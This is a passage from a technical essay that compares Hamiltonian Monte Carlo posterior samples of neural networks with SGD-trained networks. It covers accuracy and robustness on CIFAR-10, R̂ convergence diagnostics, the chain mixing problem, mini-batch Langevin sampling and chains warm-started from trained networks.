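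At T = 1, HMC beat SGD on CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Agreement is the share of images on which a method's most probable label matches HMC's. In the HMC column, it is the agreement between one chain and the other two combined.

| | HMC | 50 SGD networks, averaged | Mini-batch Langevin | One SGD network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test images | 89.6% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 83.4% |
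| Agreement with HMC, ordinary images | 94.0% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 70.9% | 77.0% | 78.8% | 71.0% |
| Agreement with HMC, corrupted images | 86.0% | 79.3% | 78.0% | 72.0% |

Most of HMC's advantage over SGD comes from averaging. HMC combines 720 networks and beats one SGD network by 6.2 points, but averaging 50 SGD networks recovers 5.1 of those points. On ordinary images, the averaged SGD networks also agree with HMC almost as often as one HMC chain agrees with the others. This is fairly good evidence that gradient training and the posterior make similar predictions when both are averaged over many networks.

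HMC's advantage over SGD also depends on leaving out augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network, trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images, reached 92.2%, above the HMC average. The two SGD networks differ in other ways, so the nine-point gap between them does not isolate the effect of augmentation. But practitioners train their networks on shifted and mirrored images, which were not used for this posterior, so a difference in features could come from the data rather than the method.

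Izmailov and colleagues point out that individual HMC samples perform worse than individual SGD networks. For some test images, the predicted probability of the correct class varies from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across samples, and only the average is well calibrated. A feature comparison would examine the hidden layers of these individual networks, so the high accuracy of the average is weak evidence about those layers.

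### Why HMC does poorly on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues tested the networks' robustness on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as added noise, at five intensities. They describe HMC as the least robust method. At high intensities, the average of 720 HMC samples did worse than one SGD network on most kinds of corruption. Over all corruptions and intensities, however, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 70.9% for HMC and 71.0% for SGD. HMC fell much further behind the other averages, which reached 77% or more.

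Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small fully connected network on MNIST digits. With strong noise added to the test images, SGD still had an accuracy of about 60%, while a single HMC sample at T = 1 had only about 20%. At T = 0.001, HMC was about as robust as SGD. They suggest that each sample at T = 1 fits the training data less well than an SGD solution does, and that averaging over samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

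The first layer may contribute as well. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in almost every training example, so the data do not constrain the weights that lead from them. These weights keep their prior size in the posterior, whereas weight decay shrinks them during training, just as it shrinks silent ReLU neurons. If there are 100 such pixels and their weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 3 adds a random input with a standard deviation of about 3 to every first-layer neuron. The weights have no effect on clean test images, where these pixels are black.

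Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.001 makes these unconstrained weights about 32 times smaller, which is consistent with the improvement. But Izmailov and colleagues also varied the prior scale at T = 1 and could not eliminate the gap, so the unconstrained weights probably explain only part of it. If these weights do contribute, the posterior and the trained network have different hidden layers even where their ordinary test predictions agree.

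### What R̂ measures

Everything so far assumes that the HMC chains sampled the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with R̂, the comparison of pooled and within-chain variance. For two long chains, their formula reduces to

R̂ = 1 + 0.75·d²/W

where d is the difference between the two chains' averages and W is the variance within a chain. Suppose both chains predict that a photograph shows a cat, with a probability that varies within each chain by a standard deviation of 0.1, so W = 0.01.

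| Average probability, first chain | Average probability, second chain | R̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.00 |

By convention, values below about 1.1 count as good. On CIFAR-10, 91% of predicted probabilities met this standard, as did 98% on the film reviews. Most individual weights also had small values, but some had larger ones, which means the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights.

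Large R̂ values for some weights are unavoidable in a network with hidden layers. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If a weight is near 1 in one chain and near −1 in another because two neurons are swapped, the same standard deviation of 0.1 gives R̂ = 301. A layer of 16 neurons has about 2 × 10¹³ such orderings, so no chain could visit them all, nor does it need to. R̂ for individual weights cannot distinguish this harmless failure from a chain missing a whole type of solution.

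### Did the chains cover the posterior?

One objection to the study is that its chains did not sample the posterior. The posterior is a distribution over weights, so chains must mix in the space of weights. According to singular learning theory, solutions that generalise well should occupy more of that space, so a correct sampler would spend more time there. If the objection is right, the chains jumped rapidly between basins of low loss, spent too much time in small ones, and therefore generalised worse than SGD.

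On ordinary test data, HMC did better than SGD on every image and text dataset in the study, so this argument's premise is wrong for such data. HMC did worse only on corrupted images, where Bayesian theory doesn't guarantee an advantage because the test data come from a different source than the training data.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. HMC's accept-or-reject step ensures that a chain that moves freely between two basins will spend time in each in proportion to that basin's probability, so frequent jumping would be a good sign. The danger is a chain that almost never crosses between basins. Izmailov and colleagues think it very unlikely that their chains jumped between isolated basins. They believe each chain explored a large connected region containing many different functions.

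Agreement between the chains doesn't prove the conclusion, though it could still be right. Suppose 90% of the posterior lies in a region where the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, and 10% lies in a region where it gives 0.3. The correct average is 0.75. If all three chains settle in the smaller region, they agree on 0.3 and R̂ is 1. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out an undiscovered region that holds most of the probability. In Barbier and colleagues' teacher-student experiments, HMC from random starts missed such a region.

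Even the predictions show signs of incomplete mixing. One chain's predictions differed from those of the other two on 6% of ordinary test images and 14% of corrupted ones, although the limited number of samples explains part of this. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose slowly over roughly the first 50 samples of each chain. However, with the same total compute, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one long chain, which suggests that separate chains did not sample very different functions.

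A sampler that mixed badly over the weights would still give correct posterior predictions if it sampled the right distribution over functions. Its features could still be wrong, because networks with the same output can have very different hidden-layer kernels, as the example with two weights showed.

A better check would compute R̂ for the entries of the hidden-layer kernel, which change when the chains represent images differently but not when neurons trade places. Izmailov and colleagues did not report this or any other comparison of hidden representations. Their closest measurement was of the spread of the weights, which for most weights was about the same in the posterior as in the prior. The network may still have learned features, since a wide network can store what it has learned in small correlations among many weights. The group released its samples, and others have already re-analysed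 the samples' predictions, so anyone could now compare the kernels across chains and with those of SGD networks.

### Sampling a million weights with mini-batches

Full-batch HMC requires too much computation for routine use. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that requires less and tests it on fully connected ReLU networks with up to 1,006,110 weights.

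Langevin sampling requires noise of a specific size, but mini-batches add uneven noise, so ordinary SGD does not sample the posterior. Zambon and colleagues measure the mini-batch noise for each weight and add only what is missing. If a weight requires noise of variance 1 and the mini-batches supply 0.03, the sampler adds 0.97. They also give each weight an artificial mass, chosen to keep the mini-batch share of the noise small. In their largest network, this sampler moved freely through the space of weights, while HMC hardly left its starting point in the same time.

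Their main task has ten classes, each with a prototype of 100 entries that are each either +1 or −1. They make examples by flipping each entry of a prototype with probability 0.355, which leaves about 10% of examples closer to another class's prototype than to their own. The largest network had about five million training examples.

Zambon and colleagues define T for the average loss per example, so their values must be multiplied by the number of examples to match the T used here. On this scale, test error was lowest, at about 11.3%, for T between 1 and 5. At T = 0.5, the samples had an error of only 1.4% on the training set but 17% on the test set. Networks trained with Adam reached a test error of 11.2% with early stopping but overfitted if training continued. The sampler's test error stayed low without early stopping.

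Here the ordinary Bayesian temperature, or one slightly above it, works best, and cooling makes results worse. On a simplified version of FashionMNIST, the sampler matched Adam's test error of about 20% at temperatures between 0.003 and 0.03, again without overfitting. The temperatures reported for that dataset are all far below 1, so these results do not show that cooling was necessary.

On the prototype task, equal test error is especially weak evidence about features, because a network can apply the best possible rule, which is to choose the prototype that matches the most entries, with a single layer of weights. Zambon and colleagues compare losses, errors, the total size of the weights and the variance of the gradients, none of which describes the hidden layers.

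### Chains that start from trained networks

The runs that Zambon and colleagues compared with Adam started from random weights, as did Izmailov and colleagues' HMC chains. But to validate their sampler against HMC, Zambon and colleagues started both methods from networks already trained with Adam. The two methods agreed to within about 2% on the loss, the training error and the size of the weights. This shows that they sample the region around a trained network in the same way, but not that they would find the same region from a random start.

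Such warm starts are common in the largest experiments, including those that Sommer and Rügamer cite. A warm start may be a sensible way to save compute when the goal is prediction, but in a comparison of features, the samples could resemble the gradient-trained network only because the chain started there.

Some approximations to the posterior reuse a trained network's features by design. The linearised Laplace method, one of the seven that Cheng and colleagues tested, fits a Gaussian around the trained weights and replaces the network's output with its linear approximation at those weights. The gradients of the output then act as fixed features, as in regression with the final NTK. Samples can make different predictions from the trained network, but they cannot learn new features.

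Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with SGD, started sampling from the trained weights for 500 passes through the data, and then returned to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, and they concluded that sampling had not destroyed whatever advantage SGD gains from its starting weights. But the result does not show whether the chain inherited SGD's features, because it may have kept them throughout, or it may have lost them and SGD may have learned equally good ones afterwards.

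Measuring the hidden-layer kernel at each stage would distinguish these possibilities. A stricter test would start several chains from trained networks with clearly different kernels, and others from random weights. If all the chains drifted towards the same distribution of kernels, the features would be a property of the posterior. If each chain kept the kernel it started with, the samples would mainly reflect the optimiser that produced the starting point.
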